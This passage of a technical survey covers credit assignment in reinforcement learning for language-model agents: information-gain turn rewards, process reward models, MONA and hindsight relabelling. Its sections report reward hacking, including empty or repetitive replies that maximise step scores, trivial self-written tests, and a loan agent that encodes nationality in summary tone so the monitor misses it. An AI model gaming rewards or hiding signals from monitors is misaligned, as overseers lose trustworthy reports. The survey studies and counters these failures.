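| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The gains can provide a signal even when every attempt in a group fails, which probably helps the smaller model most. Using differences in probability, which are closer to changes in the chance of success, lowered the 7B model's score only slightly, to 59.4. Computing the gains adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step because the program can score the answer after every turn in one pass.

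### TRACE and redundant turns

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the answer with a frozen copy of the starting model instead of the current policy. They also argue that the same gain should count for more when the answer is nearly certain. With dₜ = −ℓₜ + 0.1 as the remaining gap, the credit for turn t is

δₜ = log(dₜ₋₁ / dₜ)

If the frozen model gave the probabilities in the example above, the three searches would get 0.59, 0 and 1.03. The third search is now worth more than the first, although its information gain was smaller.

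These credits sum to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the last search. The intermediate values cancel, so an agent can't raise the total by adding useless searches. Tao and colleagues train with a version that lacks this property. Because a search may list a page that proves useful only once the agent opens it, they give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the next two, with weights proportional to 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the credits become 0.51, 0.46 and 1.03. The useless second search gets almost as much credit as the first and raises the total from 1.82 to 2.00. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation applies only to the one-step credits.

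The TRACE program multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the usual GRPO credit. It also gives the last few turns an extra share of the outcome. Unlike IGPO, it doesn't subtract a group mean from the turn credits. Because a search usually makes the answer somewhat more likely, training without this subtraction favours searching again over answering now. This fits the finding that trajectories grew longer sooner under TRACE than under GRPO. Tao and colleagues regard the growth as useful exploration.

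On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE scored 35.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 30.0% for GRPO, and 42.6% with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 36.4%. It also beat GRPO on three tests with live web search. In ablations with the smaller model, raw differences in ℓ scored 32.4% and the log-ratio scored 35.5%. The longest look-ahead tested scored 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. Each ablation was a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

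### Signs of success and revealed answers

Information gain can rise in trajectories that fail. *CIGPO* (2026), a related method, summed the gains in each of 3,972 trajectories. The average total was 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong ones, and 2.97 for trajectories that broke the required format. Higher gains therefore tend to accompany success, but *CIGPO* warns that they may simply reflect easier questions. Comparing trajectories within a group for the same question rules out that explanation, but not all others.

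The likelihood can also rise because the agent's own text contains or resembles the answer. If the agent writes "it could be Lyon or Marseille" before finding any evidence, both names become more likely answers. When the reference answer is Lyon, the guess earns a reward, and training may teach the agent to list candidates. The guess may help if the agent then checks it, but the likelihood alone doesn't distinguish a checked answer from a repeated one.

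Wang, Dai and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in questions that both the IGPO and the GRPO agents had answered correctly. They removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded on 92.0% of the 7B IGPO agent's traces and 89.0% of the GRPO agent's. They conclude that IGPO reduces reliance on spurious correlations. But the test measures the same property that IGPO rewards, which is whether a model can infer the answer from the text, and a trace that merely mentions the answer early would also pass. The results on unfamiliar datasets are better evidence. With the 7B model, IGPO's lead over GRPO was about 7.9 points on the three datasets outside the training domain and 8.5 on the four inside it, so the agent had not just learned habits that help on familiar questions.

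A single reference answer creates the opposite error when several answers are valid. One training question was who wrote "Childhood", with no further detail. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, but the reference answer was a different author, so the turn received a gain of −0.81. Wang, Dai and colleagues found that IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions and consider ambiguous questions the main cause. GRPO also penalises the final answer in such cases, but IGPO adds a penalty for the search that found it.

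Long outputs make the problem worse. For example, two correct software patches may share few tokens, so the likelihood of one is a poor measure of progress towards the other. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, known answers and suggest that coding agents may need signals from running the code.

### Predictors that go out of date

An estimator trained on an early version of the policy can become wrong as the policy improves. In the two-query example, if the agent later learns to read the results of query B and succeeds 90% of the time, an estimator frozen at the original success rates will still favour A. SPA-RL's estimator has this weakness because it learns from attempts the agent made before reinforcement learning.

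IGPO uses the current policy instead of a frozen predictor, so its measure changes during training. A policy that has memorised an answer gives it a high probability before the first search, so finding the evidence can raise that probability only slightly. TRACE keeps the measure fixed by using a frozen model. To test whether that model becomes outdated, Tao and colleagues replaced the starting model with a checkpoint from step 200. The score was 36.1% instead of 35.6%, so the choice made little difference in that run. The test covers only one model and one task, and both checkpoints estimate how easily a model could answer from the text, not how often the current agent will succeed.

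*T2SPO* (2026) estimates an agent's progress using TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from a table of examples supplied as input. During training, it updates the table with new successful trajectories without changing the network's weights. *T2SPO* reports higher success rates than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop at both model sizes tested. Updating the table can keep the estimates closer to the current policy, but a table of only successful trajectories contains no examples of actions that usually lead to failure.

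## Process reward models and reward hacking

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer. It reads the question and the steps so far, and gives step t a score

rₜ = PRM(question, steps 1 to t)

which the training program uses as the reward for that step. The labels that teach it to score can come from people. For a dataset called PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, annotators judged every step of many mathematical solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training a scorer on these judgements instead of on final answers improved performance by about 8%. In that experiment, the scorer only chose among finished answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy changes in whatever way raises the score. Reward hacking occurs when it earns a high reward through behaviour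 that the designer would not want.

### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations, which VinePPO later used to estimate values. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from the problem and the steps so far. The hard label for the latest step is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach it. With N = 8, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained the reward model on the hard labels.

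These labels measure whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. If each of N continuations succeeds with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a poor step with p = 0.1, this probability is 34% at N = 4 and 57% at N = 8. Extra continuations therefore make the hard label more lenient, but only make the soft label more precise. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the labels for 160 GSM8K steps with their own judgements. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate at N = 4, but became less accurate as N increased further.

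The labels also depend on the completer. Suppose a correct step leaves a calculation that a strong model gets right half the time and a weak one 2% of the time. With eight continuations, the strong model labels the step good 99.6% of the time and the weak one 15%. In the GSM8K check, labels from larger completers agreed better with the human judgements. A completer that had not been trained on the questions did much worse, so the labels may be least reliable on new problems.

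The scores still helped in training. PPO with a reward after each step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test the simpler option of checking answers against the reference. The step-level reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. When choosing among 256 answers to each MATH problem, it was 2.2 points better than a majority vote before PPO and 1.2 points worse afterwards.

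### Scores from probability ratios

Implicit process rewards need only outcome labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the score of a complete answer y through the probabilities that two language models give it:

R(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, π_φ is a model in training, and β sets the scale. Training raises R for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each token then has a score of its own:

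rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | y<t) / π_ref(yₜ | y<t)]

In the two-query example, suppose β = 1 and training raises the probability of query A from 0.5 under π_ref to 0.625 under π_φ. Query A then scores ln(0.625/0.5) = +0.22, and query B scores ln(0.375/0.5) = −0.29.

The scores up to token t add up to

β log E_ref[exp(R(y)/β) | y≤t]

because the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible endings sum to 1. A token's score is therefore the change in a kind of value estimate, and it depends only on the text so far. The estimate assumes that the reference model finishes the answer, and the exponential gives extra weight to the best endings, so it differs from the current policy's value. An advantage over fitting step rewards by least squares is that the scores of complete answers leave no freedom in how to split them. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

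PRIME, a 2025 method by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, brought these scores into reinforcement learning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that earlier work used them to judge finished answers, whereas PRIME computes advantages from them during training. PRIME trains the scorer online from outcome labels, which helps it adapt as the policy changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the advantage combines the token scores with the outcome reward, using a baseline like RLOO's.

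### Sums and minimums

Some process reward models estimate the chance of success after a step. Using that estimate as the reward credits a step for how likely success is, rather than for how much the step changed that likelihood. If the agent in the two-query example first restates the question, it receives 0.6 for a step that doesn't change its chance of success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that using action values as step rewards can give a worse policy the highest total reward. Advantages avoid this problem, even those of a different policy such as a completer. The advantages of a policy μ, summed along the trajectories of another policy π, average J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this average also maximizes J(π).

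Adding up correctness scores causes a similar problem. The table below uses made-up scores between 0 and 1. The logarithms in its last column follow the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the log-probability that a step is correct as the reward for that step.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.53 |
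| The same with four harmless steps | as above, plus four of 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.3 | −1.95 |
| Sound solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.55 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 |

Padding more than doubles the sum and puts the faulty solution ahead of the sound one. It leaves the minimum unchanged and lowers the sum of logarithms, but both of these measures favour a response that stops before it can make a mistake.

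Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested sums and minimums in a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The program approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight proportional to exp(−rₜ/T), with T = 0.1, and summing the results as usual.

This rule is not causal in the sense used for return decomposition, because later steps can change which step is the worst. If the first step scores 0.3, a second step that scores 0.9 gets a return of 0, while one that scores 0.1 becomes the worst step and gets 0.1, so the worse step gets the higher return. PURE mostly avoids this reversal because its reward model tends to score incorrect steps below zero. Crediting each step with the change in the running minimum would prevent it for any range of scores.

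In one of their training examples, the response had three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solution steps, which contained errors and scored −0.17 in total. Stopping after the plan would have raised the sum from 2.54 to 2.71. With the sum, the planning steps got large positive returns and most of the solution steps got negative ones. With the minimum rule, every step got a negative return, and the first incorrect step got the most negative one. Stopping early would also have raised the minimum, from −0.70 to 0.75, but the minimum rule does not make planning more likely each time the model attempts a full solution.

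Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Under the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Their best results with the minimum rule and with outcome rewards were:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
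| --- | --- |
| Outcome rewards only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum rule | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems as the outcome-only run in about 30% as many training steps. The advantage in final accuracy is less certain. One benchmark of 40 questions accounts for 4.5 of the five points between the first and last rows, although the combination also came first with two other base models. A model trained with PRIME from the same base scored 48.9%, but with different data and settings.

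When training used only step scores, the minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, outcome rewards fell sharply while the process scores rose. The model had learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores could not reflect that no solution would follow. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The baseline can also cause hacking. Subtracting the other responses' average step score once for every remaining step penalised solutions more heavily the more steps they had, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

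### Hacking in later experiments

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same collapse with a published reward model that uses the minimum. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only process scores as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero, because every response was a single sentence saying that the model would solve the problem step by step.

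Training with a second reward model, which estimates the chance of success, led to long but faulty solutions. Only its score for the last step was used as the reward. That score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the trained model's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so style accounts for 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% is hardly evidence of better reasoning, given the low accuracy. However, such a small model could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and raising the score was easier than learning to solve the problems.

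Hacking also appears when training combines process and outcome rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned a process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The remedy was to instruct the scorer to check for repetition first. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent learned to keep gathering evidence without making a final edit. Its outcome reward declined after update 30 while its process reward kept rising. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept the early guidance.

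### Are step labels necessary?

If outcomes alone were enough, training could avoid both the cost of step labels and these ways of gaming them. Jia and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not require vastly more data. They take recorded trajectories that have only a total reward, fit step rewards by least squares, and pass the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of the order of

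H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories and M the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy and the recorded policy reach them.

Errors at individual steps could cancel in the total. But if many recorded trajectories pass through the same state and then diverge, an error before that state can't cancel against all the different endings. This is why the recorded data only has to cover single steps, which can be a much weaker requirement than covering whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the first. If the state is just the step number, the single-step ratio C is 2, while the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories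 is 2²⁰, or about a million.

For a model that writes text, most of this benefit disappears. The state contains every earlier token, so different openings never lead to the same state, and C becomes the ratio for whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences. Their result also applies only to recorded data, and the bound on the number of trajectories grows with H³, a factor of 512,000 for 80 turns. Far fewer trajectories may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show that outcome rewards are nearly as efficient as step labels for today's agents. PURE's outcome-only run is better evidence, as it reached about the same accuracy as training with step scores but took longer.

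### Right answers from faulty reasoning

An outcome reward also gives the same score to a sound solution and a faulty one that happens to end correctly. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that supervising only the final answers to school-level problems produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps. However, reducing the reasoning errors behind those correct answers required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

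On average, training still discourages a mistake that usually leads to failure, but it reinforces a faulty method that succeeds more often than the alternatives. If an unsound shortcut gives the right answer 70% of the time and the model's attempts at a proper method do so 50% of the time, outcome rewards favour the shortcut.

Newer evidence includes a PURE run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined process and outcome rewards. At step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewarding these answers. Yet giving such answers 0 instead of 1 did not help much, which they say is because the model found kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The run also doubled the step scores, so it does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

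### Keeping later rewards from flowing back

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards of later steps, so an early step can earn credit by making a later evaluation easier to cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For an action a in state s, training maximises only

r(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

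where r is the immediate reward and the second term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer considers promising.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

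In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. A language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the task. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and code that passed them without solving the task. The agent trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

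In the second, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced this agent's reward but had little effect on the MONA agent, which scored close to the maximum possible without using nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment.

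The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for another reward. Heath (2026) re-examined the original data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In those data, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in a second box in 91.5% of episodes, while a MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

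The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a frozen model made the decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in a way that influenced the frozen model. Math-Shepherd's labels similarly come from continuations, so they would be unsuitable as approval. This conflicts with the advice drawn from Jia and colleagues' theorem. Advantages estimated from continuations preserve the policy with the highest return, even if that policy is a hack.

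MONA also gives up some capability. An agent can't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer fails to see the point of its steps, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players at first. It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

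Heath tested how much capability remains when a trained classifier replaces the grid's perfect overseer. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and had little opportunity to hack a task it rarely completed. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

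## Hindsight relabelling of failed attempts

A process reward model can credit the useful steps of a failed attempt, but the policy may learn to exploit its scores. Hindsight relabelling keeps the failed trajectory and replaces its goal with one that the trajectory did achieve, so it needs no step scores. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO produces no update, but relabelling can turn some of those attempts into examples of success.

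### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains hindsight relabelling with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learning program can store it as a success for that net position.

Their method, HER, requires a policy that takes the goal g as an input, written π(a | s, g). After each attempt, the program stores every step with the original goal, and again with one or more goals that the agent reached. It recalculates the reward for each goal. The stored record stays accurate because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The learning algorithm must accept off-policy data, meaning data produced under a different policy or prompt from the one in training. Q-learning does. It trains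 a network to predict the action value Q(s, a, g) by moving the prediction towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g)

where s′ is the next state.

In one test task, the agent starts with a string of n bits and each action flips one of them. The reward is −1 until the string matches a target. Suppose n = 3, the string starts as 000 and the target is 111.

| Action | String afterwards | Reward for the goal 111 | Reward for the goal 010 |
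| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the first bit | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the second bit | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the first bit again | 010 | −1 | 0 |

With the goal 010, the attempt is a success, but only the second action was necessary. The other two cancel out, which relabelling does not reveal. Q-learning can still find the direct route, because any attempt that flips the second bit of 000 shows that this single action reaches 010. But a method that gives every step of a relabelled success the same credit also reinforces the two unnecessary actions. Relabelling therefore provides a signal where there was none, but another method has to divide the credit between steps.

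With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so without relabelling the agent almost never receives a reward other than −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning solved the task only for strings of up to 13 bits, while Q-learning with HER solved it for up to 50.

Hindsight Experience Replay tests its method, HER, on a simulated robot arm that has to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a target position. The underlying algorithm solved none of the three tasks without HER and all of them almost perfectly with it. HER worked best when it replayed each step with four or eight goals, taken from states that the agent reached later in the same attempt. Goals taken from random points in training were less useful. HER helped even when only one target mattered, although the agent learned faster when it trained on varied targets.

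### Instructions as goals

The position of a box can serve directly as a new goal, but for an agent that follows written instructions, something has to write the new instruction. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network to do this. The agent moved around a grid of objects and received instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The network learned to describe what the agent had fetched by training on the final state and instruction from each successful attempt. After a failure, it wrote a new instruction to match the object the agent had picked up.

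The network needed about 1,000 successes before its labels were useful, so the method can't start if the agent never succeeds. Even after those successes, only about a fifth of the network's instructions were completely correct. The agent still improved quickly and came close to one with perfect relabelling, while ordinary Q-learning stayed near random performance. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues corrupted each of an object's four attributes with a probability of 50%. Only about 6% of the instructions were then fully correct (0.5⁴), but the agent still did about 80% as well as with perfect labels. This task probably tolerates errors better than most, because an average of 1.7 attributes was enough to identify an object.

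*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied relabelling to a language model in a method called HIR. The model received a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If its answer was wrong, the program changed "correct" to "wrong" and trained the model to reproduce the answer under the new instruction. Later methods also change the stated outcome while keeping the question the same, and use this to estimate credit. On 12 reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large averaged 67.7% with HIR, 56.2% when it imitated only its correct answers, and 34.7% with PPO. More than half of the lead over imitation came from two tasks about tracking swapped objects. HIR also added a loss term that made an answer less likely under other examples' prompts, so relabelling may not account for the whole gain.

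### Deleting the constraints a response missed

An instruction with several separate constraints is easier to relabel, because the constraints that the response missed can be deleted. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call this hindsight instruction replay (HiR), which is a different method from HIR. Program rules check constraints such as length and format, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges others such as style. A response earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

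Suppose a model is instructed to describe Lisbon in three paragraphs and under 200 words, include the word "harbour", end with a question and use no commas. Its response meets every constraint except the last, so the reward is 0. HiR keeps this example and adds a second one, with the ban on commas removed from the instruction, where the same response earns 1. Training makes the response less likely under the original instruction and more likely under the shorter one. The two instructions differ only in the ban on commas, so the model can learn from the contrast what that constraint requires.

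A reward equal to the fraction of constraints met would give this response 0.8. It would give the same score to a response that avoided commas but left out "harbour", so the reward alone would not show which constraint each response missed. HiR keeps that information, but it doesn't locate the error within the response. Under the original instruction, the first word receives the same penalty as the commas.

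For each instruction q, the model writes m = 6 responses, and the program selects k = 2 failed ones to replay. It chooses those with the highest scores

F(y) = F_div(y) + λF_int(y)

F_int is the fraction of constraints met. F_div is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model was, summed over the response:

F_div(y) = −Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ log pₜ,ⱼ

where pₜ,ⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item j at position t. The weight λ grows with the training step s:

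λ = 2 × 1.05^s

Zhang, Yao and colleagues intend selection to shift gradually from varied responses to those that meet most constraints, but the formula as printed makes the shift drastic. A response of 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 has F_div = 150, while λF_int is at most 2 at the start. Constraints therefore hardly affect the choice at first, and long responses have an advantage. By step 200, λ is about 35,000 and entropy does little more than break ties.

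Let q′ be the shortened instruction. The objective has one term for the new responses y and one for the replayed responses y′:

J = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ L(ρᵢ,ₜ, Aᵢ,ₜ) + (1/k) Σᵢ (1/|y′ᵢ|) Σₜ L(ρ′ᵢ,ₜ, A′ᵢ,ₜ)

L(ρ, A) = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the advantage estimated from the rewards, and clipping limits each update, as in GRPO. The ratios are

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | q, y<t) / π_old(yₜ | q, y<t)

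ρ′ₜ = π_θ(y′ₜ | q′, y′<t) / π_old(y′ₜ | q, y′<t)

The model wrote the response for q but now trains on it for q′, so the second ratio compares probabilities under two different instructions. This ratio corrects only part of the bias from this mismatch. The two terms are averaged separately, so each replayed response has three times the weight of a new one (1/2 against 1/6).

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 instructions and tested them on seven instruction-following benchmarks. The table averages their published scores, which measure how often a response met every constraint.

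| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Reward only for meeting every constraint | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Reward for the fraction met | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Replay with random selection | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| HiR | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

Replay with random selection accounts for 58% to 76% of HiR's gain over the all-or-nothing reward, so the selection rule matters less than relabelling itself. HiR also beat imitation of GPT-5's responses on every benchmark. Training with preference pairs beat HiR only on FollowBench with Qwen2.5-7B.

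DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some gains could reflect its biases. IFBench is a useful check because it uses code to verify whether responses meet its constraints, and its designers chose types of constraint meant to be new to models. On IFBench, HiR beat the fractional reward by 3.6 to 4.2 points. The largest improvements over the untrained models were on MulDimIF, but that project also supplied some of the training data.

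### Writing a new goal for a failed agent run

An agent's task may have no list of constraints to delete. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, has a language model write a request that the failed run would have satisfied. The method has four stages:

1. A failure detector classifies what went wrong and decides whether the run contains anything useful. It discards runs with serious faults, such as invented observations, and gives the others a weight w between 0.3 and 1.
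2. An outcome extractor lists the facts that the agent found and the things it achieved.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new request from this list, along with a confidence score. Qwen2.5-72B then compares the request with the full trajectory and gives its own score. If either score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o-mini may try again, up to three attempts in total.
4. The program turns the accepted pairs into training data. One format teaches the agent to reproduce the trajectory in response to the new request. Another treats the trajectory as a better match for the new request than for the original, much like HiR's contrast between two instructions.

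If no request passes both judges, the published algorithm can fall back on one without Qwen's approval, provided GPT-4o-mini's confidence in it is at least 80% of the threshold. The best threshold in Ding's tests was 0.5, so a confidence of 0.4 could be enough.

In one of Ding's examples, a user asks for the labels and details of their open issues in a software project that have had no updates in the last 30 days. The agent opens a list of 11 issues and applies a date filter, which leaves the eight with recent updates. It then reports eight open issues and no old ones. The relabelled request asks for all the user's open issues, with labels and dates of the last update. Both judges accepted it, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the 11 issues and their details had appeared on the page.

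This label is doubtful. The agent's final answer mentions eight issues, but the new request asks for all 11. The original task also seems to have been possible, since the three issues the filter removed were presumably the old ones. Opening the list was a good step for either request, but training on the whole trajectory also reinforces the filter and the wrong summary.

Ding tested the method on WebArena, which contains tasks on working copies of websites, and ToolBench, which tests the use of online software tools. For WebArena, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 training tasks, and the method accepted new requests for 2,144 of the failures. The table gives success rates on 200 separate WebArena tasks and, in the last row, the gain on ToolBench.

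| Training data | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.7% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Failures with their original goals | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Successes only | 22.3% | 29.9% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| AgentHER | 29.9% | 37.7% | 26.5% | 24.8% |
| AgentHER's gain over successes only, ToolBench | 7.6 points | 8.1 points | 11.4 points | 10.7 points |

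On WebArena, AgentHER scored 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than training on successes alone, which is about 15 to 17 more of the 200 tasks. The strongest competing method, which adds reusable workflows drawn from successful runs, scored about four points lower than AgentHER.

The second row of the table is Ding's equal-volume control, which uses the same 3,000 failures without relabelling to test whether more data alone would help. Even these mislabelled runs raised success by four to six points over no training, perhaps because the models learned the format of the tasks from them. AgentHER's much larger gain shows that its processing of the failures helps beyond the effect of the extra data.

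The new goals probably don't explain the whole difference, though. In another test with Qwen2.5-7B, Ding paired trajectories with random requests, and the model scored 20.4%. That is far below AgentHER's 26.5%, but above both the control (13.9%) and training on successes alone (17.8%). The random requests were wrong too, so some other part of the method must explain the gain over the control. Preference training may be that part, since removing it lowered AgentHER's score to 24.0%.

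Three annotators checked a sample of the new requests without seeing the original goals or the judges' scores. On WebArena, they rejected 10 of the 169 pairs that one judge had accepted (5.9%) and 4 of the 137 that both judges had accepted (2.9%). With so few errors, the true rate with two judges could plausibly be between about 1% and 7%. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the second judge removed six bad pairs along with 26 good ones. On ToolBench, the error rate with both judges was 4.0%. Removing the confidence filter raised the error rate to 15.0% on WebArena and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate to 22.3%.

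Relabelling also depends on the failed run containing something worth learning. In a version with one judge, relabelling incomplete runs improved WebArena results by 11.0 points, while relabelling runs that ended in tool errors improved them by only 2.0. Ding then repeated the process with failures from the trained 7B model. Success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that passed the checks fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

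### One new goal for a whole group

HiR and AgentHER give each selected failure its own new goal, and every accepted example counts as a success. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead compare several failures under the same new goal. They trained models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. When a GRPO group has few or no successes, a vision-language model describes what the robot did in one failed attempt. It then scores every attempt in the group against that description, giving unclear cases 0.5.

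Suppose a robot fails in all eight attempts to put a green container in a bowl, but in two of them it puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead. Under the original instruction, all eight rewards are zero, so there is no update. Under "put the tape in the bowl", those two attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, so GRPO gives a credit of +1.73 to each of the two and −0.58 to each of the six. The new goal produces both positive and negative examples, although all the steps of an attempt still share the same credit.

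On a real robot, this method raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. In simulation, it matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. The benefit depends on the new tasks sharing objects or movements with the original one.

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, run the agent again with the rewritten task as a new assignment, and about half of the original failures become successes. They store the results in a written knowledge base that the agent can consult later, and they leave its weights unchanged. The second run takes more compute than relabelling alone, but it tests whether the agent can complete the new task when that task is in its prompt.

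## The bias of hindsight relabelling and its corrections

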